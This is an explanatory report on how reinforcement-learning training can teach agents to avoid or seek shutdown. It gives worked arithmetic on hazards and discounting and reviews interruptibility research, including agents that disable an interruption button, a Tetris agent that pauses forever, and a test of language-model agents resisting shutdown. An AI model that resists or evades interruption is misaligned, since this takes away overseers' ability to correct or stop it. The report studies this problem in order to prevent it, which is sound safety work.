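# Exogenous and behavior-contingent interruption: when training teaches an agent to avoid being cut off

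## How reinforcement-learning agents are trained and how their runs end

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error, without being told which actions are right. The agent acts in an environment, which might be a video game, a simulated robot body or a conversation. After each action, the environment returns a number, the reward, that scores what happened. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by more reward become more frequent.

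A reinforcement-learning agent trains over many separate attempts at a task. An attempt often ends because the agent has finished the task, but it may also end because a timer runs out, a server crashes, or a person presses a button. Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have asked whether an agent can learn to avoid such interruptions, so that training on an ordinary task leaves it with a habit of resisting shutdown. The answer depends on the arithmetic of training, which takes a few terms to explain.

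### One robot, three jobs

A simplified version of the warehouse robot in Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) works a shift of three jobs. For each job, the robot can either sort a box inside the warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. Fetching has the higher reward because the owner cares more about the boxes outside.

The state describes the situation when the agent makes a choice. For this robot, the number of jobs left is enough; a real one would also need its position, its camera image and its battery level. An action is one of the options in that state, here sort or fetch. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing, usually a set of probabilities. An untrained robot might choose either action with equal probability. An episode, or run, is one attempt, from the first job to whatever ends it.

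The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot gets a reward of 1 for each box it fetches or 0.6 for each box it sorts. Fetching three boxes gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and sorting three gives 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486, or about 1.63.

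Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. The mathematical reason is that a task without an end could otherwise have an infinite return, and the practical one is that discounting favors getting things done sooner. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. The survey also notes that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at the next step, so the standard formula already includes a chance of stopping, even without outside causes such as a server crash. Setting γ to 0.95 is like expecting to last about twenty steps, which is two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

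The last basic quantity is value, the average return from a given state if the agent keeps following its policy. The coin-flipping robot earns an average of 0.8 per job, so the value with one job left is 0.8. With two left it is 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52, and with three left about 2.17. After the last job it is zero, because there is nothing more to earn. Value also measures the return lost when a run stops early, which for this robot averages 1.52 if it is halted with two jobs left.

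### How rewards change behavior

An agent does not start out with these values and has to estimate them. The patient way is to play each episode to its end, add up the return, and nudge the estimate toward it. Many algorithms instead use bootstrapping, which means plugging in the learner's own estimate of a later state's value in place of rewards it has not yet observed. The simplest version looks one step ahead:

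V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s) is the current estimate for the agent's previous state, r is the reward it just received, s′ is its new state, and η is a small step size. Suppose the robot's estimate is 2.00 with three jobs left and 1.52 with two jobs left. It fetches a box and earns 1. The reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state is 1 + 0.9 × 1.52, or about 2.37, which is 0.37 more than the old estimate. With η = 0.1, the estimate for three jobs left rises to about 2.04. The robot makes this update after one job, before the shift ends.

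No next state follows the last job, so the new evidence there is the reward alone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the same rule for open-ended tasks, using the reward alone where the task itself ends and the reward plus the discounted estimate everywhere else. When something other than the task stops the run, the programmer has to choose what value to enter for the missing future, and many choose without noticing. For example, if a power cut halts the robot with one job left, the training code can enter either zero or 0.8.

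Q-learning is one way to turn estimates of return into behavior. It estimates the return for each action in each state, assuming the agent makes the best known choices afterward. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally tries a random one.

The other common method, the policy gradient, adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. It compares how an action turned out with how things usually turn out from that state. For the coin-flipping robot, the value at the start of its shift is 2.17. If it fetches first, it can expect 1 + 0.9 × 1.52 = 2.37, which is 0.20 above the usual result, and if it sorts first, it can expect 1.97, which is 0.20 below. The update makes fetching more likely the next time the robot is in that state and sorting less likely, in proportion to those gaps. As the robot improves, the usual result rises too. Once it always fetches,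 the value at the start of the shift is 2.71, exactly what it can expect from fetching, so the gap is zero and the update stops making fetching more likely.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one, so that one lucky batch of episodes cannot change the agent's behavior too much.

Neither method records why a return was high. The robot may have chosen the better job, or it may have collected more rewards because the run lasted longer than usual. The return counts the same in either case, so the length of a run can affect what an agent learns.

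### How a run can end

Episodes end in roughly five ways.

- The agent succeeds. The robot finishes its third job, or a maze runner reaches the exit.
- The agent fails. The robot tips over and cannot get up. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that Pardo and colleagues trained, the run is over once the body sinks below a height of 0.7 meters.
- Time runs out. Hopper's standard version stops after 1,000 steps however well the hopping is going. Engineers often set such limits just to restart the agent somewhere new and give it more varied experience.
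- Something breaks: a machine runs out of memory, or the simulator hangs.
- A person shuts the agent down, because it is doing damage or because it is time to go home.

Success and failure are endings defined by the task. A time limit, a crash or a human shutdown can also stop a run that would otherwise have continued. Here, "cut-off" means any such event, regardless of who or what causes it.

An agent's behavior often affects when its run ends. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a chatbot, where each conversation is one episode and its length depends partly on what the chatbot does and partly on how the user responds. A robot that drives carefully tips over less, but its driving doesn't affect whether a run ends because a distant server runs out of memory.

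The model's parameters, the stored numbers that fix its policy, survive the end of a training episode. The training procedure uses the record of the finished run to update them, and the next episode starts from a fresh state, usually with the agent's short-term memory wiped as well. A model can go through millions of endings this way and get better at its task. When a run is cut off, the model loses the rest of that run's rewards.

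"Self-protection" here means behavior that keeps a run going. It requires no fear of death or concept of a self. Q-learning on the warehouse task stores six numbers, one for each action in each of three states, and these are enough to encode a preference for staying in operation. Orseau and Armstrong mention another example, a game-playing agent that learned to pause Tetris forever so as not to lose. Trying to stop engineers from deleting or retraining a model would be a different behavior, and the way runs end in training affects it only if a habit of prolonging runs carries over to it.

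An agent might also learn to cause a cut-off. If the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step it spends working, a shorter run gives a higher return. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to rule out both seeking and preventing interruption.

### The red button

Laurent Orseau, at Google DeepMind, and Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considered a robot that learns on the job under human supervision. The supervisor occasionally has to press a "big red button" to stop it from doing something harmful. If pressing the button keeps the robot from collecting rewards it was about to receive, then after many interruptions it may learn to avoid them, for instance by disabling the button.

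Orseau and Armstrong cite Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom for the earlier concern that a superintelligent agent would resist being switched off because shutdown lowers its expected reward. That agent would have to foresee the shutdown and plan around it. The red-button version of the concern requires only an ordinary learning algorithm and an operator who keeps interrupting it.

In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, it rains half the time. When the robot is caught outside in the rain, a person has to shut it down quickly and carry it in, so it gets no reward for that job. The average reward for fetching is now 0.5, while the reward for sorting is still 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the owner's priorities have not changed. They argue that this happens because the learning process treats the human interventions as part of the task, though the humans did not mean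 them to be. They warn that discarding the interrupted episodes to fix this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. They spend most of the paper proving that some learning algorithms avoid the problem or can be modified to avoid it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley announced the work as an attempt to formalize one part of "corrigibility", its term for an agent's readiness to help its operators correct or replace it rather than resist them.

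An interruption in Orseau and Armstrong's sense takes over the agent's behavior for a while, and the run may continue afterward. A cut-off is harsher because the agent also loses the remaining jobs. Suppose the robot is choosing whether to sort or fetch first and plans to sort for the rest of its shift. If it loses only the first job to rain, fetching first is worse than sorting first by 0.10. If rain ends the whole shift, fetching first is worse by 0.61, with a value of 1.01 compared with 1.63 for sorting first.

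But rain can stop the robot only when it has gone outside. If a power failure instead ended the shift on half of all jobs, indoors and outdoors alike, with no reward for the interrupted job, the robot would face far more cut-offs than one that can shelter from the rain. Fetching would be worth half the sum of 1 and the discounted value of the jobs to come, and sorting would be worth half the sum of 0.6 and that same value. Fetching would therefore be worth more at every point in the shift, as it was when nothing ever stopped the robot. The robot would have no reason to stay indoors, because doing so would not make a power failure less likely. The general claim is that reinforcement learning pushes an agent toward protecting itself from a cut-off only if its actions change the chance of that cut-off.

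## The argument: when a cut-off creates pressure to avoid it

The contrast between rain and power failures follows from the formula for an action's expected return when something might stop the run, so it does not depend on the warehouse.

### Separating out the hazard

Suppose an agent in state s takes action a, collects the reward r(s,a) and heads for a new state s′. The hazard, written h, is the probability that a cut-off stops the run at this step. If the run survives, the agent continues from s′ and can expect V(s′), the value of that state. If it doesn't, the learner enters the cut-off value, B, in place of the missing future. B is zero if the training code treats the cut-off as the end of the task, which is called termination. If the code treats it as an outside interruption of a task that would have continued, called truncation, B is the estimated value of the last state. The average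 over both outcomes is

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[(1 − h)V(s′) + hB]

Q(s,a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward, and E averages over the states the action might lead to. The agent keeps the reward for the step on which the cut-off falls, unlike the robot in the rain. (If it loses that reward too, the formula gets longer but the argument stays the same.) Collecting the terms that contain h gives

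Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − γ E[h(V(s′) − B)]

The last term multiplies the chance of a cut-off at this step by what the agent loses if it happens, which gives the expected loss.

Training compares actions, so the difference between two Q values matters more than either value alone. Take two actions that lead to the same next state, with rewards r₁ and r₂ and hazards h₁ and h₂:

Q₁ − Q₂ = (r₁ − r₂) − γ(h₁ − h₂)(V − B)

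The last term is the direct pressure, the part of a training update that favors an action because the action changes the hazard. It is zero if the two hazards are equal or if V equals B, and nonzero otherwise. Even a frequent cut-off that takes away all the agent's remaining reward drops out of the comparison if both actions carry the same risk of it.

Actions usually lead to different states, which makes the comparison slightly more complicated. If B = 0 and the hazard is the same everywhere, the future part of the comparison is γ(1 − h) times the difference in value between the two states. The agent therefore discounts the future more heavily and may come to prefer quick rewards, but it can't gain anything by choosing an action based on its hazard. If both actions are equally safe now but one leads toward states where cut-offs are common, V(s′) is lower for that action, and the agent learns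 to turn away several steps before reaching those states.

*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) attaches a discount factor to each transition between states and sets it to zero where an episode ends. In this notation, an agent with a fixed hazard and B = 0 has the same effective discount, γ(1 − h), whatever it does, whereas an agent that can change its hazard can partly choose its discount.

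*Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) derives the policy gradient for runs that stop at a random time, including times that depend on the path the agent takes. The usual formula, which weights each action by its Q value, still holds. It needs no extra term for the policy's effect on run length, because Q already includes that effect. One version of the formula also multiplies the whole update by the average run length, which makes the learning steps larger when runs are longer but doesn't favor one action over another.

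### Fast or careful

The warehouse robot now works an open-ended shift, with γ still at 0.9. On each job it can drive fast and earn a reward of 1, or drive carefully and earn 0.9. There is only one state, so the value V of always making the same choice, with reward r, satisfies V = r + γ[(1 − h)V + hB].

Suppose first that the power fails on 10% of jobs, however the robot drives, and that the learner assigns zero value to the future after a failure. Then V = r / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), which is 5.26 for fast driving and 4.74 for careful driving. Without power failures, the values would be 10 and 9. The failures reduce the fast robot's value by almost half but don't change its behavior, because driving carefully would reduce its reward by 0.1 per job and prevent no failures.

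Suppose the shift is ended not by power failures but by a supervisor, who ends it on 10% of fast jobs and 5% of careful ones. Careful driving is now worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.21, so it beats fast driving at 5.26. The robot has learned avoidance, meaning behavior that gives up some immediate reward to lower the hazard.

The pressure already appears in a single update. If a robot that always drives fast does one job carefully, it loses 0.10 in reward but gains 0.9 × 0.05 × 5.26, or about 0.24, from the lower hazard, for a net gain of 0.14. Careful driving would come out ahead at any reward above about 0.76 per job, so lowering the hazard by five percentage points is worth almost a quarter of the reward for a fast job.

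Finally, the supervisor stays but the training code changes. When the supervisor ends the shift, the code uses the robot's estimated future earnings instead of zero. B then equals V, so the hazard term disappears and the values return to 10 and 9. The robot drives fast again, although the supervisor still stops fast driving twice as often.

| What stops the run | Value entered at the cut-off | Always fast | Always careful | The robot learns to drive |
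|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power failure, 10% either way | Zero | 5.26 | 4.74 | Fast |
| Supervisor, 10% fast, 5% careful | Zero | 5.26 | 6.21 | Carefully |
| Supervisor, 10% fast, 5% careful | Estimated value of the last state | 10 | 9 | Fast |

An experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) isolates the effect of that coding choice. A human expert watched a policy during further training and could hit an emergency stop. The researchers marked each stop as a termination and attached no reward or penalty to it. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode was enough to teach this avoidance because the policy could no longer collect later rewards. The paper concludes that the theoretically correct choice for its method is not to mark these stops as terminal.

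### When the agent seeks the cut-off

In the warehouse example, the robot lost value when its shift was cut off, so V − B was positive. If we subtract 2 from every reward, fast driving gives a reward of −1 per job and the alternative gives −1.1. The alternative is now reckless driving, which makes the supervisor end the shift on half of all jobs. With B = 0, fast driving is worth −1 / 0.19 = −5.26 and reckless driving is worth −1.1 / 0.55 = −2.00. The robot chooses reckless driving, despite its lower reward per job, because it tends to end the shift sooner.

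Adding a constant to every reward normally does not change which policy is best for an agent whose run never ends, because it shifts the value of every policy equally. The same holds here with truncation, where the values would be −10 for fast driving and −11 for reckless driving, so fast driving would still be better. With termination, the constant matters a great deal, because the value assigned at the cut-off stays at zero while all the other values shift.

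Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly and maximizes its expected reward. They defined death as the point after which the agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions, and showed that this is equivalent to entering a state with zero reward forever. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive return, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

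The same arithmetic causes problems in adversarial imitation learning, where one program learns to tell an agent's behavior from an expert's and the agent earns reward for fooling it. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, noticed that common implementations count everything after the end of an episode as zero. If the reward formula can only produce positive numbers, the agent may put off finishing. In their example, the goal is two steps away. From their numbers, walking straight there returns about 0.77, while going back and repeating the first step before finishing returns about 1.06. Formulas that produce negative rewards have the opposite effect, and agents learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias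 and termination bias. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy was to learn a reward for the state after the end, which amounts to learning B instead of assuming it is zero. The episodes in their example end in success rather than a cut-off, but the learner does the same calculation.

B can also be negative. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, describe a small grid where an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 on every step. The direct route crosses a tile where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. An early interruption therefore leaves the agent with close to −100 points instead of close to +50, so the risk of interruption lowers the direct route's average return by about 75 points. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a longer route to press a button. Pressing it plainly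 increases the expected reward, though the designers wanted an agent that would not press it. They note more generally that when shutdown gives a return of zero, the agent can gain by either preventing shutdown or causing it, unless its expected future reward is also exactly zero.

An obvious fix, known as utility indifference, is to give the agent a reward at shutdown equal to the return it would otherwise have received, so that B = V. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) identifies a problem with a simple version, in which this reward equals the return the agent expects once it reaches the state where someone can press the button. That removes the hazard term at that step but leaves γE[V(s′)] in place, so the agent still has an incentive to avoid the button state if that state has a lower value than the states around it for some other reason. Setting the reward to what the agent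 would have received by avoiding shutdown removes this incentive, but if the agent is exactly indifferent, nothing determines which action it picks.

### Two meanings of "exogenous"

"Exogenous" means coming from outside. In discussions of shutdown, it can mean that someone or something other than the agent causes the cut-off, or that the probability of the cut-off is the same whatever the agent does. Only the second, statistical meaning matters to the formula, because h doesn't represent who or what causes the cut-off.

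Exogenous and behavior-contingent interruption are easy to confuse. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe discounting as a way to model random termination that is independent of the agent's actions, and give someone shutting down a robot as an example. This description fits a night watchman who switches everything off at random, but not a supervisor who switches off robots that drive badly. They add that a constant discount may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions.

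*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) uses "exogenous" differently from this report. It applies the term to cases such as a passenger stopping a self-driving car out of discomfort. The passenger is outside the agent, but in the paper's model the chance of a stop rises as the agent's bad driving accumulates. This report calls that a behavior-contingent cut-off, meaning one whose probability changes with the agent's actions, directly or through the states they lead to. The rain shutdown in Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse is also behavior-contingent, even though a person carries it out.

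The cause can be internal and still be exogenous in the statistical sense. If a faulty chip inside the robot fails at random, at the same rate whether the robot is driving or idle, the robot cannot protect itself. But if the chip fails more often when the motors run hot, the robot can protect itself by keeping them cooler.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define the statistical sense precisely. They call an event "unriggable" if, after any history of observations and actions, the expected chance of the event is the same under every policy the agent could follow from there. In their example of a riggable event, a robot hands out over-18 wristbands at the door of a concert and later works at the bar. It earns reward for serving people with wristbands, so it gives one to everybody. A cut-off is exogenous if the event "the run is cut off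 at step n" is unriggable for every step n.

The definition covers every policy, including ones the agent has not found. A reset timer that the agent could disable with an obscure command is therefore not exogenous, but the command cannot affect training until the agent tries it. Only the behaviors the agent explores during a given stretch of training matter for that stretch.

### Warnings the agent can see but not influence

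Pressure to avoid a cut-off arises when the cut-off depends on the agent's actions, but not merely because it depends on the agent's observations.

Suppose the warehouse has a lamp that lights up when the power supply is unstable. The hazard is 0.5 while the lamp is on and 0.1 while it is off, and nothing the robot does affects either the lamp or the power. The robot is carrying its last load, which it can leave at a near shelf for a reward of 0.6 now or take to a far shelf for a reward of 1 on the next step. The far shelf is worth 0.9 × (1 − h). That is 0.81 with the lamp off, so the robot goes to the far shelf, and 0.45 with the lamp on, so it chooses the near one. The robot responds to a higher risk of being cut off by taking a smaller reward sooner, which does not make a power failure any less likely.

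The robot also has no reason to break the lamp. If the lamp is on half the time, the robot earns an average of 0.705 on its last load. If it couldn't see the lamp, it would face an average hazard of 0.3, and its best option would be to always go to the far shelf, which would earn an average of 0.63.

Suppose instead that the lamp marks an aisle where a supervisor stops robots half the time. A detour through the next aisle cuts the reward at the far shelf from 1 to 0.9 but has a hazard of only 0.1. The detour is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, compared with 0.6 for the near shelf and 0.45 for the marked aisle, so the robot learns to take the detour. The lamp gives the robot the same information as before, but the robot can now use it to avoid the dangerous state.

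*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws this distinction with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. It can have a "response incentive", a reason to let a variable influence its decision, if the variable affects useful information that the agent has when it decides. The lamp and the unstable power supply allow only a response incentive, while the supervised aisle allows both.

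They have a third notion, value of control, which applies to anything the agent would benefit from setting if it could. The power supply qualifies because the robot would earn more reward if someone gave it a switch that prevented failures, even though nothing in its training has rewarded it for looking for one. Their criteria cover a single decision, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The criteria identify which incentives are possible in a diagram, but measuring how strong those incentives are requires the hazard formula.

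Time limits are the most common cut-off that an agent can see but not control, and Pardo and colleagues built several tasks around them. In one, the agent can wait for a reward of 0 or jump for a reward of 1, but after jumping it loses 1 on every remaining step. An agent that can see how much time remains can learn to wait until the last moment and then jump.

Another of their tasks, Queue of Cars, combines a visible time limit with a risk the agent controls. A driver stuck in traffic earns a reward only by reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time, which ends the episode. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent with access to the clock learned to adjust its risk-taking to the time left and the distance to the exit. One slot from the exit, with one step left, overtaking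 succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two steps left, and ignoring discounting, waiting first gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, while overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, if the car stays put the remaining 10% of the time. So the agent should risk a crash only on the last step. The approaching time limit, which the agent can't change, lowers V in the formula, so the agent has less future reward to lose and less reason to avoid the crash, which it can influence.

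Hurrying is a borderline case. An agent that finishes in ten steps instead of twenty is less likely to lose its reward to a random crash, so its behavior does change its overall chance of being cut off. The definition of an exogenous cut-off therefore refers to the hazard per step, which hurrying doesn't change. An agent trained under random crashes may well learn to hurry, but it won't learn to disable whatever causes them, because nothing it did in training made a crash less likely on any given step.

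### Which premises could fail

The claim is close to a theorem when it concerns only direct pressure, but extending it to how a trained agent will behave requires several premises.

1. Training favors actions according to their estimated return. This holds for standard methods, but the details vary, and some algorithms ignore certain avoidable cut-offs. That can remove a pressure the formula predicts. It doesn't create one where the hazard is the same for every action.

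2. The learner assigns the cut-off a different value from continuing, so V ≠ B. This depends on the training code and can be checked there. The emergency-stop experiment suggests that a single setting can decide the outcome.

3. If no available action changes the hazard, now or in any state it leads to, then no action has an advantage because of its hazard. This is algebra, and an experiment cannot overturn it. An apparent counterexample would mean that the hazard differed after all, or that another premise had failed.

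4. The learner's estimates reflect the real hazards. Several things can go wrong here. Pardo and colleagues note that an agent without a clock sees a fixed time limit as a random chance of ending, and that this apparent chance depends on its own behavior. An agent that stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps sees a chance of 1/T of ending there, while one that always leaves sees none. Recorded data can mislead in another way. If human drivers slow down in thunderstorms and the power also fails in thunderstorms, a learner that doesn't know about the weather may conclude that slow driving causes power failures. It could then learn to avoid a cut-off that its actions don't affect. The opposite error is possible too. Martin and colleagues showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns about its environment from a single lifetime, becomes more confident that it is safe each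 time it survives a risk, because it never observes its own death. Ordinary training escapes this particular problem as long as the records of interrupted runs go into the updates.

5. Avoidance after training comes from pressure during training. This is the premise most open to challenge. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews an argument by Krakovna and Kramar about an agent that meets a new kind of state after training. Many different reward functions would have produced the same behavior in training. If all of them are equally likely to be what the agent learned, and the agent cares enough about the distant future, then most of them favor staying on in a suitably constructed new situation. The argument makes no use of a training-time hazard, so removing every avoidable cut-off from training would not answer it. It does depend on the assumption that the candidate reward functions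 are equally likely.

Language-model agents cast further doubt on the fifth premise, because they learn from a great deal of human text before any reinforcement learning begins. *SurvAIval* (2026) tests such agents for behavior that prevents, delays or reverses their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. It varies eight pressures that might make this behavior more likely, such as whether deletion is permanent and whether anyone reviews the agent's actions. An agent that resists in such a test might have learned to do so from avoidable cut-offs in training, or from something else. The test result alone can't distinguish these explanations, which would require comparing agents whose training differed only in whether they could affect the hazard.

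## Random crashes: a risk the agent cannot change

The simplest exogenous cut-off is a server crash that occurs at random, at the same rate whatever the agent does. Frequent crashes can deprive an agent of most of its reward, but they change its behavior only by making it more short-sighted.

### Why a constant hazard works like a discount

Suppose a crash ends the run with probability h at every step. The agent collects a reward t steps from now only if the run lasts that long, which happens with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Discounting already multiplies the same reward by γᵗ, so its weight in the expected return is

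γᵗ(1 − h)ᵗ = [γ(1 − h)]ᵗ

An agent with γ = 0.9 and a 10% chance of crashing at each step has the same expected return as an agent with γ = 0.81 that never crashes. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that this equivalence between crash risk and discounting holds for every policy, state and action. Random crashes can therefore change which policy is best only in the way a lower discount factor would.

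The crashes can still change what the agent chooses. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in five steps. Without crashes, the later reward is worth 1.18 at γ = 0.9, so the agent waits. With the crashes, it is worth only 0.70, so the agent takes the smaller reward.

Dewanto and Gallagher, who credit the result to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook, state that the length of the run must follow a geometric distribution, which means that the chance of a crash on the next step never depends on how long the run has lasted. The number of die rolls needed to get a six follows the same kind of distribution. An aging machine that fails more often over time breaks this condition, so no single discount factor can represent its crash risk. The agent still has no safer action to choose, however, so training still puts no direct pressure on it to avoid being cut off.

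The other condition is that the agent earns nothing after the crash. Suppose the training code instead gives a penalty of −10. At a 10% hazard and γ = 0.9, this lowers the expected return of every job by 0.9, however the robot drives. Fast driving is then worth 0.53 and careful driving 0, compared with 5.26 and 4.74 before. The gap is the same, so even a heavy penalty for crashing doesn't teach the robot to drive carefully. In a task that the robot can finish, the penalty would give it a reason to hurry.

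*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses the equivalence in the other direction, choosing a discount factor from the expected life of a machine. A process that runs in hourly steps and has a 70% chance of lasting twenty years needs a γ of about 0.999998. Many reinforcement-learning agents use a γ closer to 0.99, so they already discount as if they were far less reliable than most machines. If the server crashes once in 10,000 steps, the effective discount factor falls only from 0.99 to 0.9899.

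### When the crash rate is unknown

An engineer may know that servers crash at random without knowing how often. Suppose half of them crash on 1% of steps and the other half on 20%, and the agent can't tell which kind it is using. The average hazard is 10.5%. 41% of runs last twenty steps, compared with 11% if every server had the average hazard. A run that has lasted that long is almost certainly on a reliable server, so its expected hazard on the next step has fallen to about 1.3%, although no server's hazard has changed.

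Averaging over a whole range of possible rates can produce hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γᵗ. As Fedus and colleagues recount, Peter Sozou showed this in 1998 for a hazard rate λ that follows an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are more likely than high ones. At a known rate λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). The average over all rates is

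∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the survivors are the ones with low hazards. By the formula in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022), an expected hazard rate that starts at 0.05 falls to 0.025 after twenty steps.

Hyperbolic discounting allows preferences to reverse. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people take the money today. If the stranger instead offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Waiting makes sense then because an offer that has stood for a year will probably stand for one more day. Under a constant, known hazard, the same person would make the same choice both times.

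Fedus and colleagues built an agent that discounts hyperbolically. A hyperbolic curve is a weighted average of many exponential ones, so their agent learns separate Q values for many discount factors and combines them. They tested it in Pathworld, where the agent only decides which path to follow. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. The agent trained without hazard. In the test, each episode had its own hidden crash rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05.

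The hyperbolic agent estimated the values of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the best single discount factor had an error of 0.566. A discount factor of 0.975 was enough to pick the best path, but it gave the wrong values for the others. For instance, a hundred-step path with a reward of 10 is worth 1.67 on average, but a discount factor of 0.975 gives it a value of 0.80.

This advantage depended on knowing the distribution of crash rates. The agent's error rose to 0.493 when it assumed a mean of 0.1 instead of 0.05, and to 0.814 when it assumed 0.025, which was worse than the best single discount factor. The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, in 14 of 19 Atari video games. But a version that learned all the Q values and still acted on a single discount factor did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning about several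 time horizons at once, and to have little to do with crashes.

Schultheis and colleagues point out that the policy in this method doesn't change over time, so it can't reproduce preference reversals. Their method makes value depend on how long the run has lasted. They also prove that under some hyperbolic discounts, including the one above, a steady positive reward in an endless task has infinite value, because the most reliable servers keep going for so long. The value would be finite if the hazard were known and above zero.

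In both methods, an agent that survives longer has reason to be more patient. The crash rate is hidden but is the same for every action, so the agent has no reason to look for protection.

### Background risk weakens other avoidance

Random crashes also affect how an agent responds to dangers it *can* avoid. They lower the value of continuing, so the agent has less to lose from any other cut-off.

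Suppose the robot can earn 1 per job with a 5% risk of a cut-off, or give up 0.1 of reward per job to remove that risk. Random crashes happen at the same rate either way, and every cut-off has a value of zero. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Chance of a random crash per job | Pay 0.1 to remove the 5% risk | Accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.00 | 6.90 |
| 10% | 4.74 | 4.34 |
| 30% | 2.43 | 2.49 |
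| 50% | 1.64 | 1.75 |

Without crashes, safety is well worth what the robot gives up for it. The robot stops making that trade once the crash rate passes about 23%, so it doesn't make it when half of all jobs end in a crash anyway.

However, adding random crashes to training would be a poor way to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown. At a crash rate of 23%, the average run lasts only about four jobs, too short for the robot to learn anything that takes longer. Even that rate would be too low if avoiding shutdown reduced the robot's reward by less. If removing the 5% risk reduced reward by 0.01 per job instead of 0.1, the crash rate would have to exceed 81% before the robot stopped removing it. If removing the risk did not reduce reward at all, the robot would remove it at any crash rate below 100%.

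Short-sightedness also hides dangers that are certain but distant. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats discounting as a random stopping time that is independent of the agent's path, and measures safety by the chance that the agent is still alive at that time. If the agent is certain to die at exactly step m, this chance is 1 − γᵐ. For death at step 30 and γ = 0.9, it is 96%. Lowering the effective discount to 0.81 raises it to 99.8%, although the agent still dies at step 30 unless it is stopped sooner.

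### Chance correlations in finite data

All of this is true on average, but a learning agent sees only a limited number of runs. By chance, some of its actions will come just before a crash, which lowers their measured return.

In a batch of 100 jobs, half fast and half careful, where each job has a 10% chance of a crash, we expect five crashes in each group. But seven among the fast jobs and four among the careful ones would not be unusual. The careful jobs would then look safer by six percentage points, more than the real difference of five points in the earlier supervisor example. An update on this batch would push the robot toward careful driving.

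The next batch is just as likely to push it the other way. A policy-gradient update multiplies the return by the gradient of log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. If the expected loss from crashes is the same after every action, its average effect on the update is proportional to

Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ π(a|s) = 0

because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1. Over 10,000 updates of similar size, a consistent push adds up to 10,000 times its size, while random pushes typically add up to only about 100 times theirs.

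A single agent can still learn a superstition. If a Q-learning agent's first few fast jobs happen to end in crashes, it may underrate fast driving and rarely try it again. Another agent with the same code could happen to crash early while driving carefully, and learn to avoid that instead. Training many agents with different random seeds helps show whether a habit is due to chance. Superstitions should vary from agent to agent, so a habit that the agents share suggests a real pressure in training.

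### Crashes that only look random

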